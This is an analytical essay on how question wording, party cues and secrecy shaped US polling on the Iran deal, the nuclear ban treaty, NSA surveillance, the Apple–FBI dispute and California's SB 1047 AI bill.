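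Inspectors had permanent access to Iran's declared nuclear sites. To enter any other place, such as a military base, they needed evidence of suspicious activity, and Iran could appeal to a council of the countries that had signed the deal. The council would decide by majority vote, and the whole process could take no more than 24 days. That delay would obviously give Iran some time to hide evidence of cheating, but only specialists can judge what it could hide, or how likely inspectors were to suspect the right building in the first place. Of the voters CISSM surveyed, 79% found the complaint about the 24 days convincing, including 71% of Democrats, most of whom went on to back the deal.

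### The deal with and without a description

Within a week of the Iran deal's announcement, a *Washington Post* and ABC News poll found a majority for it, while a Pew Research Center poll found more people against it than for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Do Americans support the Iran deal?* (2015) attributed the difference mainly to wording. Pew asked people how much they had heard about the agreement and then, "From what you know, do you approve or disapprove of this agreement?" The *Post* and ABC first told people that the deal would lift economic sanctions "in exchange for Iran agreeing not to produce nuclear weapons", that international inspectors "would monitor Iran's facilities", and that sanctions would return if Iran "is caught breaking the agreement".

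Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015) compares the results of Pew's poll, which ran from 14 to 20 July, with those of a poll by the Post and ABC, which ran from 16 to 19 July.

| | Pew, no description: for / against / no opinion | Post-ABC, terms described: for / against / no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 33% / 45% / 22% | 56% / 37% / 7% |
| Republicans | 13% / 68% / 18% | 41% / 54% / 5% |
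| Democrats | 50% / 27% / 22% | 69% / 25% / 6% |
| Independents | 31% / 47% / 23% | 56% / 37% / 7% |

Among Democrats, opposition was almost the same in both polls, and nearly all the extra support in the Post-ABC poll matched a drop in the share with no opinion. Among Republicans, support was 28 points higher in the Post-ABC poll, and lower opposition accounted for half of that. HuffPost's *Contradictory Iran Polls Show Why It Matters How You Ask* suggests that people fall back on party when they know little about an issue. The partisan gap in disapproval was 41 points in Pew's poll and 29 in the Post-ABC poll.

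But the Post-ABC description also left out what opponents disliked about the deal, such as the 24 days, the expiry of the main limits after 10 to 15 years, and the roughly $100 billion in assets that Iran would get back. The Washington Free Beacon (2015), a conservative news site, called the description's language favourable. Republicans may have moved further only because more of them opposed the deal to begin with and had just heard one side of the argument.

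Other pollsters described the deal differently that summer. The table draws on The Iran Primer, a United States Institute of Peace website that collected the questions. The table's last column leaves out people without an opinion, because some pollsters offered "not sure" as an answer and others did not.

| Dates in 2015 | Pollster | What people heard | For | Against | For, among those with an opinion |
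|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–20 July | Pew | No terms | 33% | 45% | 42% |
| 20–25 August | Quinnipiac | No terms | 25% | 55% | 31% |
| 14–16 July | YouGov | Limits on nuclear activity in return for lifting sanctions | 43% | 30% | 59% |
| 16–20 July | *LA Jewish Journal* | Restrictions that make weapons harder to produce, in return for lifting sanctions | 28% | 24% | 54% |
| 16–19 July | Post-ABC | No weapons in return for lifting sanctions; inspectors; sanctions return if Iran cheats | 56% | 37% | 60% |
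| 13–16 August | CNN/ORC, first half of sample | Major restrictions and more inspection in return for easing sanctions, but the programme continues | 50% | 46% | 52% |
| 13–16 August | CNN/ORC, second half | Should Congress approve the deal "aimed at preventing" an Iranian weapon? | 41% | 56% | 42% |

Every poll that described the exchange found a majority in favour among people with an opinion. YouGov did not mention inspectors, yet its result in the last column is almost the same as that of the Post and ABC, who did. Perhaps mentioning inspections added little support once people knew what Iran was giving up. This is weak evidence, because YouGov surveyed people online and the Post and ABC by telephone, and those who chose "not sure" may have been leaning against the deal.

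CNN's second question stated the aim of the deal, and a majority still wanted Congress to reject it. The question left out the terms, mentioned Congress, and was about the agreement President Obama's government had made rather than a type of agreement. Any of these could explain the nine-point difference between the two halves.

### Support without confidence

The Post and ABC also asked how confident people were that the agreement would stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and only 35% were at least somewhat confident. Since 56% supported the deal, at least 21% of the public, or more than a third of the deal's supporters, must have supported it without being confident that it would work. By contrast, more than half the supporters of missile defence in 2000 stopped supporting it when they heard that many scientists thought it unlikely to work.

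CISSM's survey suggests an explanation. From 17 to 20 August 2015, the researchers gave 702 registered voters a briefing, critiques of the deal with a rebuttal to each, and arguments about three alternatives. They had checked the material with congressional staff and other experts. Large majorities found the critiques of specific terms convincing, but only modest majorities found the rebuttals so. Even so, 52% recommended approval. The researchers then asked the rest which alternative they preferred, and approval rose to 55%, with 72% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 33% of Republicans in favour.

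The alternatives had looked worse. Eight in ten thought Iran was unlikely to return to the talks and make concessions, and as many thought it was unlikely to give in to military threats. A voter can reasonably support an agreement she doubts if she doubts the alternatives more. Pollsters who ask only whether a measure will work, or only whether people favour it, will miss this kind of support.

CISSM gave everyone the same briefing, so its survey cannot show what the briefing changed. A smaller test by iMediaEthics (2015), a journalism ethics website, comes closer to measuring such an effect. From 6 to 9 August 2015, interviewers asked 481 people whether Congress should support or oppose the agreement, "or are you unsure?" They read the Post-ABC description to another 519 people and asked them to make the same choice, without offering "unsure". Without the description, 17% were in favour,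 24% against and 57% unsure. With it, 44% were in favour, 40% against and 14% unsure.

The two groups differed both in whether they were given the description and in whether they were offered an easy way to avoid giving an opinion. The interviewers partly corrected for this by asking unsure people in both groups which way they leaned. Counting those who leaned, support was about 26% without the description and 47% with it, and opposition was about 34% without it and 42% with it. So the description seems to have led many people to form an opinion, and made opinions somewhat more favourable.

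The new support was mostly weak, however. The interviewers asked people how upset they would be if Congress did the opposite of what they wanted. With the description, the share of the sample who supported the deal and would be upset if Congress opposed it was 10 points higher, while the share who supported it but would not be upset was 17 points higher. Nearly all the additional opponents, by contrast, said they would be upset. The totals of 44% for and 40% against do not show that opponents cared far more.

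Few people could have supplied the description themselves. Asked what the agreement was meant to do, 25% of the first group correctly said it was meant to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and 11% thought it allowed Iran a limited number of them. In the press release iMediaEthics' *Poll*, polling director David Moore objected that people who have received information "no longer represent the general public". A commentary in the University of Maryland's *The Iran Deal* replies, in effect, that members of Congress need to know both the public's first reaction and what people would say after a briefing. Moore's objection matters most for predicting how much pressure Congress will feel, while the briefed answers are more useful for learning what voters would choose if they had time to study the deal.

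Even when people are briefed, their response depends heavily on who writes the briefing. The day before the announcement, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, tested messages against the deal on 865 voters. Schreiber's *Iran Nuclear Deal Messaging* reports that 85% of those familiar with the agreement, and 79% of the rest, were concerned by the message that it would dismantle the sanctions and inspections that had kept Iran in check. Within a week, most respondents to the Post-ABC poll supported a deal after hearing that inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities. Evidently, people who cannot check a claim about inspections can accept either version. The two results do not strictly conflict, though, because someone can be concerned about an agreement and still favour it.

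### A summer of campaigning

Supporters and opponents campaigned for public support that summer before Congress voted. Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015) reports that approval dropped from 33% in July to 21% in early September, while disapproval rose only from 45% to 49%. In the Post-ABC poll, which still described the deal in its question, support fell from 56% to 51% and opposition also rose four points. Opposition therefore grew little in either poll, and Pew's larger drop in approval came mostly from people who now gave no opinion. Despite the campaign, the share in Pew's poll who had heard nothing about the deal grew from 21% to 30%.

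Among everyone who said they had heard a lot about the agreement, including independents, approval fell from 43% to 34%, but views changed little among the Democrats and Republicans in that group. Approval among these Democrats was 74% in July and 76% in September, while disapproval among these Republicans went from 84% to 90%. Zaller's model predicts that attentive partisans will resist persuasion in this way. Approval among all Democrats fell from 50% to 42%, so the whole loss came from those who had heard little or nothing, whose approval must have fallen from about 39% to 25%. But Pew interviewed different people each time, and its September sample included only about 100 Democrats who had heard a lot.

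Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about the technical question of whether Iran's compliance could be monitored. In July, among people who had heard of the deal, 69% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that the United States and international agencies could do this. Democrats have no special knowledge of how to detect centrifuges. Party cues may have directly shaped their view of the inspectors, or they may have decided to support Obama's deal first and then felt they should trust the monitoring.

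### Did people follow their leaders?

Obama sponsored the Iran deal, and Republican leaders opposed it and invited Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to speak about the threat from Iran. In February 2016 the polling firm Gallup found 30% of Americans in favour and 57% against, with approval at 51% among Democrats and 9% among Republicans. Sherman's *Netanyahu May Have Shaped Americans’ ‘Sour National Mood’ on Iran Deal* reports that Gallup suggested Netanyahu and the Republicans had probably influenced these views. That is plausible, but a poll taken after the speeches cannot show what people would have thought without them.

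Later events suggest that leaders can fail to turn the public against an agreement. President Trump attacked the Iran deal for years before withdrawing from it in May 2018. That month, Common Dreams (2018), a progressive news site, reported that 56% of registered voters backed the deal in a Morning Consult/Politico poll, matching the poll's record high. Trump's opposition may have kept Republicans against the deal while making Democrats like it more.

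In June 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran, Trump's government reached a memorandum of understanding with Tehran. A poll that month by the Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 58% of voters thought the deal would be at least somewhat good for the United States. The parties were again clearly divided, but this time Trump's base was strongly confident, while traditional Republican voters were less so. Only 25% of all voters thought Iran would honour the terms if it could keep a nuclear programme. The White House later promoted a poll in which a right-wing firm called the memorandum a "peace deal to end the war" and found 60% support, according to Jewish Insider's *White House promotes poll touting American support for Iran MOU* (2026).

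Trump's supporters appear to have changed sides in response to a party cue. But the two agreements differed, and so did the circumstances, since in 2015 nobody was asking Americans to choose between a deal and a war already under way. To isolate the effect of the cue, researchers would have to describe the same agreement to everyone and randomly vary who they say endorsed it, which none of the polls described here did.

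In a January 2022 experiment, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of the 2015 Iran deal, showed them arguments for and against it, and asked again. Each of four groups read arguments on a different theme: the deal's merits, alliances, American security, or trust and verification. Respondents weren't told who had made the arguments, so they could not use party loyalty to decide which to believe. On average, support fell by about seven percentage points, while opposition rose by three and "don't know" responses rose by four. Supporters still outnumbered opponents afterwards. The theme made no measurable difference. People who initially opposed the deal were the least likely to change their minds.

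These results qualify the Maryland commentary's claim that people like the deal more as they hear more about it. A description of the terms raised support in 2015, but a pair of opposing arguments lowered it in 2022. Voters in CISSM's study also heard opposing arguments but became slightly more favourable, perhaps because they also had to consider the alternatives.

How much the speaker's identity matters seems to depend on the issue. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) found that on some international questions even experts from the other side could shift opinion, while on others only partisan messages did.

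### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which UN members negotiated in 2017, bans countries that join it from possessing nuclear weapons. As with the Iran deal, citizens cannot easily detect violations. The problem is larger here because a government that gave up its arsenal would need assurance that no rival had hidden a few warheads. The US government has not joined the treaty and has tried to discredit it.

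Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested whether that campaign could work on a public that mostly favours disarmament. In a national survey experiment with 1,219 Americans, they showed people official arguments against the treaty. These arguments concerned security, international institutions or the norm against possessing nuclear weapons. They also tested social group cues, which signal where people like the respondent stand.

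Both kinds of cue turned people against the treaty. The official arguments were the most effective, and those about security and institutions had stronger effects than the one about norms. The content of the arguments apparently mattered as well as their source, because if respondents had simply been following their government, it should not have made much difference which of its arguments they read.

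The security and institutional arguments may not have worked equally well, even though the difference between them was not statistically significant. If the researchers divided their sample evenly among the three official arguments, a group cue and a comparison group, each group had about 240 people. At that size, a difference of up to nine percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

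In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reanalysed the data, reproduced the main result and found no errors that would undermine it. They also found that women responded more to the security arguments and men to the institutional ones. Because they used the original answers, their check supports the analysis but does not show that a new sample would react the same way. In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons repeat that cues against the treaty can significantly weaken support for it.

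None of the cues had much effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear arms, though support for the treaty fell. Herzog and colleagues conclude that Americans may still want to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually, but a majority for immediate disarmament is "far from assured".

This result fits both of the usual accounts of opinion on arms agreements, that people follow their leaders and that people's prior views about nuclear weapons limit how far leaders can move them. Respondents changed their view of the treaty without changing their view of its goal. One would expect this with a measure that is technically hard to assess, because people know whether they dislike nuclear weapons but have to rely on others to tell them what a treaty would do about them. People's prior views are not much of an obstacle to a government that wants to defeat the treaty, because it does not need to make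 anyone like nuclear weapons.

The Iran polls also fit this account. Hardly any American wanted Iran to have a bomb, so leaders on both sides argued about whether the deal would prevent one. In CISSM's poll, 68% of voters were convinced by the argument that the deal made an Iranian weapon more likely, and 56% by the argument that it made one less likely.

Public dislike of nuclear weapons may be less firm than the treaty experiment suggests. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, studied support for using nuclear weapons rather than support for a treaty. He ran parallel experiments on the American public before and after the conflict in Ukraine began, and on a group of US military officers and strategists after it began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, and the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. A person can evidently want to abolish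 nuclear weapons and still approve of using one in a particular crisis. A leader who argued for using one might therefore meet less resistance than the public's general views suggest.

According to Logan, the gap exists because most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. Members of the public who knew more, or for whom the issue mattered more, were less willing to support nuclear use, which put them closer to the officers and strategists. On the Iran deal, by contrast, the Democrats and Republicans who had heard the most were far apart. Both findings make sense if people who pay attention mainly learn what their own side's leaders think. The specialists in Logan's study were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whereas politicians had split by party over Iran.

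Knowledge may not be what made Logan's respondents cautious, though. He could not assign knowledge at random, and people who already fear nuclear weapons may read more about them.

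## Secret surveillance and locked phones

In June 2013 journalists began reporting on classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former government contractor. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls as part of its counterterrorism work. Officials said these records were only metadata, such as phone numbers and call times, and did not include what people said.

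Interceptors and centrifuges are hard for citizens to judge because the science is difficult. The telephone programme was also secret. Officials who knew what it had achieved could not discuss the details, and most outside experts did not know them. Secrecy is therefore a separate obstacle with different remedies. A government can publish the facts or let outsiders with security clearance examine them, but publishing every detail of an interceptor would not help most people judge whether it works.

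KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, pointed out that a pollster's choice of details affects answers much more when a programme is classified and few people have heard of the agency running it.

The programme's secrecy did not stop people from forming beliefs about it. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) reports a July survey in which 63% thought the government was also collecting the content of calls and emails, although the president had said it was not. In the same survey, 70% thought the government used the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism, and 56% thought the courts did not limit the programme adequately. Yet 50% approved of the programme and 44% disapproved. Even among those who believed the government had read or listened to their own communications, 40% approved.

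### The parties change places

Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013) compares a poll from the week of the first leaks with one that ABC News and the *Washington Post* ran in January 2006, soon after the first reports of NSA surveillance under President Bush. Between the two polls, Republicans became much less accepting of the agency's methods and Democrats became much more accepting. Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak* (2013) makes a similar comparison for privacy, using a 2006 poll by Gallup and *USA Today*. The table gives these results and two others from Pew's 2013 reports.

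| Share who said | Dates | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's surveillance was acceptable | January 2006, June 2013 | 75% → 52% | 37% → 64% | 51% → 56% |
| They would feel their privacy violated if the government had their data | May 2006, June 2013 | 28% → 68% | 77% → 53% | 57% → 63% |
| News media should report secret methods against terrorism | May 2006, July 2013 | 26% → 43% | 59% → 45% | 47% → 47% |
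| The government should be able to monitor everyone's email if officials say this might prevent attacks | July 2002, June 2013 | 53% → 45% | 41% → 53% | 45% → 45% |

Taken alone, the last column suggests that little happened. The five-point rise in the first row is no larger than the variation within January 2006, when ABC and the *Post* found 51% early in the month and 56% later.

The first row compares answers to very different questions. In 2006, interviewers described the NSA listening to the calls and reading the emails of people suspected of involvement with terrorism, without court approval. In 2013, they described secret court orders to track the call records of "MILLIONS of Americans". Washington Monthly's *Changing attitudes in how we think about surveillance* (2013) noted that these differences push opinion in opposite directions. Without changing their principles or following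 a party leader, a Democrat who cares mainly about court orders could have rejected the first programme and accepted the second, while a Republican who wants the government to watch suspects and leave everyone else alone could have done the reverse.

The privacy questions match better. Both were about the government obtaining the respondent's own data, and neither mentioned courts or suspects, but the 2006 question covered only telephone records and the 2013 question added internet activity. Republicans moved by 40 points and Democrats by 24, although one might have expected these answers to be the most stable, since people need no technical knowledge to say how they would feel about their own records.

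The email question had the same wording in both years, and answers to it changed much less. Only 165 Republicans answered it in 2013, so their eight-point drop could be due to chance. The earlier poll also came less than a year after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when people in both parties had unusual reasons to accept monitoring.

The pattern fits party cues, because Bush ran the surveillance in 2006 and Obama ran it in 2013, but people can also react to a change of president without copying anyone's position. A Republican might reasonably have feared that a Democratic administration would use the records against its opponents. In July 2013, 87% of supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, thought the government used the data for purposes other than fighting terrorism. When Pew asked those people what the other purposes were, 32% said political ends or targeting opponents.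 They were judging the motives of the people running the programme, as a sensible listener should in Lupia and McCubbins's model.

The change of president was apparently not enough to shift Republicans' main concern from security to civil liberties. In October 2010, when Obama had been president for almost two years, 58% of Republicans worried more that anti-terrorism policies did too little to protect the country, while 25% worried more that they restricted civil liberties too much. By July 2013 Republicans were divided, with 38% more worried about protection and 43% about liberties. Many may have reacted only when they learned what the government was doing. The share of Democrats who worried more about civil liberties also rose over those years, from 33% to 42%, although their own party held the White House.

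### Courts, terrorism and sixteen descriptions

In the same week as Pew's June poll, Gallup found 37% of Americans in favour of government efforts to "compile telephone call logs and Internet communications" and 53% against. The Los Angeles Times article *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013) attributed much of the variation among that week's polls to wording, an explanation the newspaper later gave for polls on the Iran deal too. In the surveillance case, Pew tested the explanation with a randomised experiment.

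In its *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013), Pew Research Center asked 2,002 adults whether they would favour or oppose government data collection. Interviewers asked some people about phone calls and others about emails. They told some that the government would collect only data such as dates and times, and others that it would collect recordings or full text. They added "with court approval" for half the sample, and "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" for half. Combining these four choices gave 16 descriptions.

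Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports that mentioning court approval raised support for government surveillance by 12 points and mentioning terrorism raised it by nine. Support was almost the same whether the programme covered calls or emails. It was highest, at 41%, when people heard that the government would collect only metadata, with court approval and to fight terrorism. It was lowest, at 16%, when they heard that the government would collect content and interviewers mentioned neither courts nor terrorism.

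Pew does not give a separate figure for metadata. But if the effects simply add up, mentioning courts and terrorism accounts for 21 of the 25 points between the most and least popular descriptions, leaving about four for the difference between metadata and content. This estimate is rough, because only about 250 people heard each of those two descriptions, but it suggests that officials who kept insisting they collected only metadata were relying on one of their weaker arguments.

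Court approval made a bigger difference, even though hardly anyone could know how the court examined the government's requests. Respondents may have taken the phrase to mean that someone independent had checked, or only that the programme was legal. In the survey that found 56% dissatisfied with the courts' limits, that group disapproved of the programme by 62% to 36%, while those who thought the limits adequate approved by 75% to 21%. The experiment is better evidence than the survey that court approval affects support, because people who already like a programme may assume that its overseers do their job.

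The experiment also informs the comparison between Bush and Obama, because the descriptions had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats. Wording of this kind could therefore raise or lower support in both parties, but it could not reverse which party was more supportive. If the mention of court orders in 2013 added about 12 points in each party, removing that effect would shrink the Democrats' gain from 27 points to about 15 and increase the Republicans' loss from 23 to about 35. However, Pew did not vary whether the government was watching suspects or millions of people. If Republicans care about that difference more than Democrats do, it could explain part of the drop in Republican support.

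More people opposed than favoured the programme under every description, but Pew's other July survey found a slight majority of those with an opinion in favour. Pew thinks verb tense explains the difference. Interviewers in the experiment asked whether people "would" favour the government collecting data, while those in the other survey asked about collection already under way. This is plausible, since people may look somewhat more favourably on a programme that already exists, but Pew did not test it by randomly varying the tense.

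### Whether the records had stopped any attacks

In June 2013, 53% of Americans said the government's collection of telephone and internet data had helped prevent terrorist attacks, and 41% said it had not. Only 7% said they did not know, although the evidence was largely classified. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to think it had helped (59% to 52%). The president's party also had more faith in a technical claim its members could not check on the Iran deal.

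Some people thought the programme worked but did not approve of it. Among Republicans and Republican-leaning independents who supported the Tea Party, 44% said the collection had probably helped prevent attacks, but only 29% approved of it. So at least a third of those who thought it had helped did not approve, presumably because they disliked the loss of privacy or distrusted the people in charge. This is the reverse of the Iran deal, which many people supported despite their doubts about it.

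Official reviews of the programme's usefulness came after these polls, so the polls cannot show how the findings affected support. Support may not have simply followed the evidence. Geller, in *More Americans support Apple than FBI in iPhone battle, poll shows*, reports the results of a repeated NBC News and *Wall Street Journal* question about how far the government should go in using technology to track terrorists. In July 2013, 56% worried more that it would go too far and violate people's privacy, and 36% that it would not go far enough. By December 2015, after a series of terrorist attacks, the figures were 40% and 55%. The attacks may have changed people's priorities regardless of what they thought of the collection of telephone records. But the question was about monitoring in general, so support for collecting those records could have fallen while support for other methods rose.

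### One phone or every phone

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had Farook's iPhone but not its passcode, and ten wrong guesses could trigger a function that erased the data. In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI bypass that function, but Apple refused.

The technical question was whether helping the FBI unlock this phone would weaken security on others. Apple would have to write software that removed the phone's protection against repeated passcode guesses. Federal officials said that the software would be limited and would put no other user at risk. Security experts replied that it could leak and might then be used against almost anyone, according to Inquirer's *Majority of Americans back FBI in battle with Apple* (2016). Citizens cannot easily judge whether Apple could restrict such software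 to one phone or keep it from thieves. Apple also warned that the government would come back with more phones to unlock, a legal risk that citizens can judge more easily.

Some polls found more support for the FBI and others found more for Apple, though never a majority for Apple. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) found that 51% wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 38% did not. In a Reuters poll from the same week, published in Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline 2.23.2016* (2016), 46% agreed with Apple's refusal and 35% disagreed. Voters had sided against the company in Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016), but registered voters leaned towards it in a March poll by NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in Chew's *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America* (2016).

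| Dates in 2016 | Pollster | What people heard | With the FBI | With Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 February | Rasmussen | Apple says the privacy of all its customers is potentially at stake | 50% | 36% |
| 18–21 February | Pew | The FBI says access is important to its investigation; Apple says unlocking could compromise other users' information | 51% | 38% |
| 19–23 February | Reuters/Ipsos | Apple fears that it will have to help in later cases unrelated to national security, opening the door to hackers | 35% | 46% |
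| 3–6 March | NBC/*Wall Street Journal* | This is a matter of national security; or the government would use the tool in other cases, and hackers or foreign governments might steal data | 42% | 47% |

Techdirt's *The Way You Ask The Questions Matters* (2016) argued that Reuters and Ipsos had given only Apple's side, while Pew had tried to balance the two. That difference does not explain all the results in the table. Rasmussen also gave a reason only for Apple's side, yet Apple lost by 14 points. NBC and the *Journal* gave reasons for both sides, and Apple led by less than the margin of error.

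Both polls that favoured Apple mentioned hackers, and neither of the others did. Perhaps people who hear only about "privacy" or "information" think they are choosing between privacy and safety from terrorists, and choose safety. Hackers and foreign governments are dangers too, so mentioning them gives people a safety reason to side with Apple. But the two polls that favoured Apple also mentioned later cases that had nothing to do with national security, which could also have raised support for Apple. The polls differed in method and timing too. Ipsos interviewed people online, while Pew and Rasmussen telephoned, and by March the public had heard two more weeks of argument.

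Pew's question also simplified the dispute by using the word "unlock". The court had asked Apple to help bypass the phone's erase function, not to unlock the phone itself. NPR's *Poll: Apple should help FBI unlock terrorism suspect's iPhone* (2016) quotes a Pew researcher, Alec Tyson, who called the wording "our best judgment about the clearest way to ask the question". But "unlock" may have hidden the reason for the technical dispute by making the request sound like opening a single phone.

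A CBS News and *New York Times* poll in March, quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2016), asked separately about the danger to other phones. Half of respondents said Apple should unlock the phone and 45% said it should not, but two thirds thought that unlocking it was at least somewhat likely to make other iPhones more vulnerable to hackers. So at least 17% of respondents, about a third of those who sided with the FBI, wanted Apple to help despite thinking this likely. They may have thought the risk small or the investigation worth it. Convincing people that Apple was right about the technology would not have won all of them over.

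People who owned an iPhone had the most to lose if Apple was right, but 47% of them told Pew that Apple should unlock the phone, while 43% said it should not. Among owners of other smartphones, the split was 53% to 38%. Each sample had only about 300 people, which is too few to show that the two groups really differed.

Pew found that 56% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats sided with the FBI. But independents who leaned Republican backed the FBI by 58% to 32%, while those who leaned Democratic backed Apple by 55% to 34%. Committed Democrats may have been more willing to trust the Justice Department because Obama was president, but Pew's poll cannot confirm this. Ipsos found a wider party gap, with 54% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans supporting Apple, according to AppleInsider's *New poll says public sides with Apple over FBI*.

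Pew, Ipsos and Rasmussen all attributed the warning about other users to Apple in their questions. People had good reason to discount a warning from a company with products and a reputation to protect. None of the questions mentioned that independent security experts shared Apple's worry, so the polls cannot show whether knowing this would have increased support for Apple.

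## California's SB 1047 and its contradictory polls

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California State Senate, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and guard against catastrophe. Between May and September, pollsters reported support for the bill ranging from 28% to 82%. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

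### What the bill asked of developers

The final text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered adapted versions of such a model if the extra training passed a lower threshold and cost more than $10 million.

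Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to publish the plan, with sensitive parts removed, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

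If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that only just passed the threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

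Voters can decide for themselves whether a company should pay for a disaster it took too little care to prevent, but they can't tell whether the bill's thresholds of $100 million and 10^26 operations separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Anthropic (2024), an AI developer that wrote to Newsom about the bill in August, noted that the threshold would cover large developers and largely exempt smaller ones. Even if both are right, voters would not know how many dangerous models the bill would miss.

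Specialists struggled to interpret other parts of the bill. In the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), the policy researcher Dean Ball said it was very hard to know what the required "reasonable care" would mean for such a fast-changing technology. He thought nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant either. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, added that it was unclear which tests would show whether a model could cause critical harm. Wiener had told Frazier that the language was not ambiguous.

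The bill would at least have reduced secrecy. Anthropic pointed out that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans or what their tests had found. Published plans and audits would have made both easier to verify, but most voters still could not have judged whether the tests were any good.

### Who asked, and what they found

Nearly every poll on SB 1047 came from an organisation with a stake in the result. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post by a supporter, names three co-sponsors of the bill, including the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security Project Action. The Center's lobbying arm commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and Economic Security Project Action commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby,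 promoted a poll described in Bold Decision's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that says it aims to "pressure lawmakers to take action" on AI, ran several more polls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, hosts the July questionnaire as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The earlier August figures come from AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, and the late August figure comes from The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. AIPI wrote the September questions with Ball, who opposed the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

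A dash in the table means the published summary omits the detail. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or, in the Chamber's poll, neutral.

| Dates in 2024 | Sponsor | Sample | What people heard | For | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters in California | Tests before release, and safeguards if the tests reveal a danger | 77% | – | – |
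| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | – | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters in California | A new state agency; fines for small startups; companies may leave | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| Late August | AIPI | – | Safety tests and liability, opening as in July | 70% | – | – |
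| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with questions by AIPI and Ball | 1,018 likely voters in California | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | 71% |

The two polls for the bill's co-sponsors used almost identical wording and got almost identical results, although one surveyed Californians in May and the other surveyed the whole country after a summer of public argument. Their description of the bill gave no reason to oppose it, and support in the May poll rose to 82% after people heard more about its main provisions. Respondents were also told that "if testing shows" a model could cause catastrophic harm, the company must add "reasonable safeguards". They could easily take that to mean that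 tests would find the danger and safeguards would remove it. Missile defence had also polled well when interviewers described its purpose and left people to guess its success rate.

YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, without offering "not sure", and 80% said he should sign. Economic Security Project Action used that figure in the headline of *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). But support was two points higher than on the first question and opposition eight points higher. If everyone who had already given an opinion kept it, four in five of those who had been unsure chose rejection.

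### The Chamber's question

The Chamber's poll began by describing SB 1047 as a bill that would create a new state regulator to decide how companies could develop AI models. The claim about a new regulator was nearly accurate at the time of the interviews, when the bill provided for a Frontier Model Division within an existing agency, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The claim about the regulator's power was exaggerated, since developers would have written their own safety plans, though Anthropic had complained that the division's guidance would be too prescriptive. Three days after the interviews ended, Wiener removed the division from the bill, as Calvin, a supporter of the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Chamber was still promoting the poll at the end of the month.

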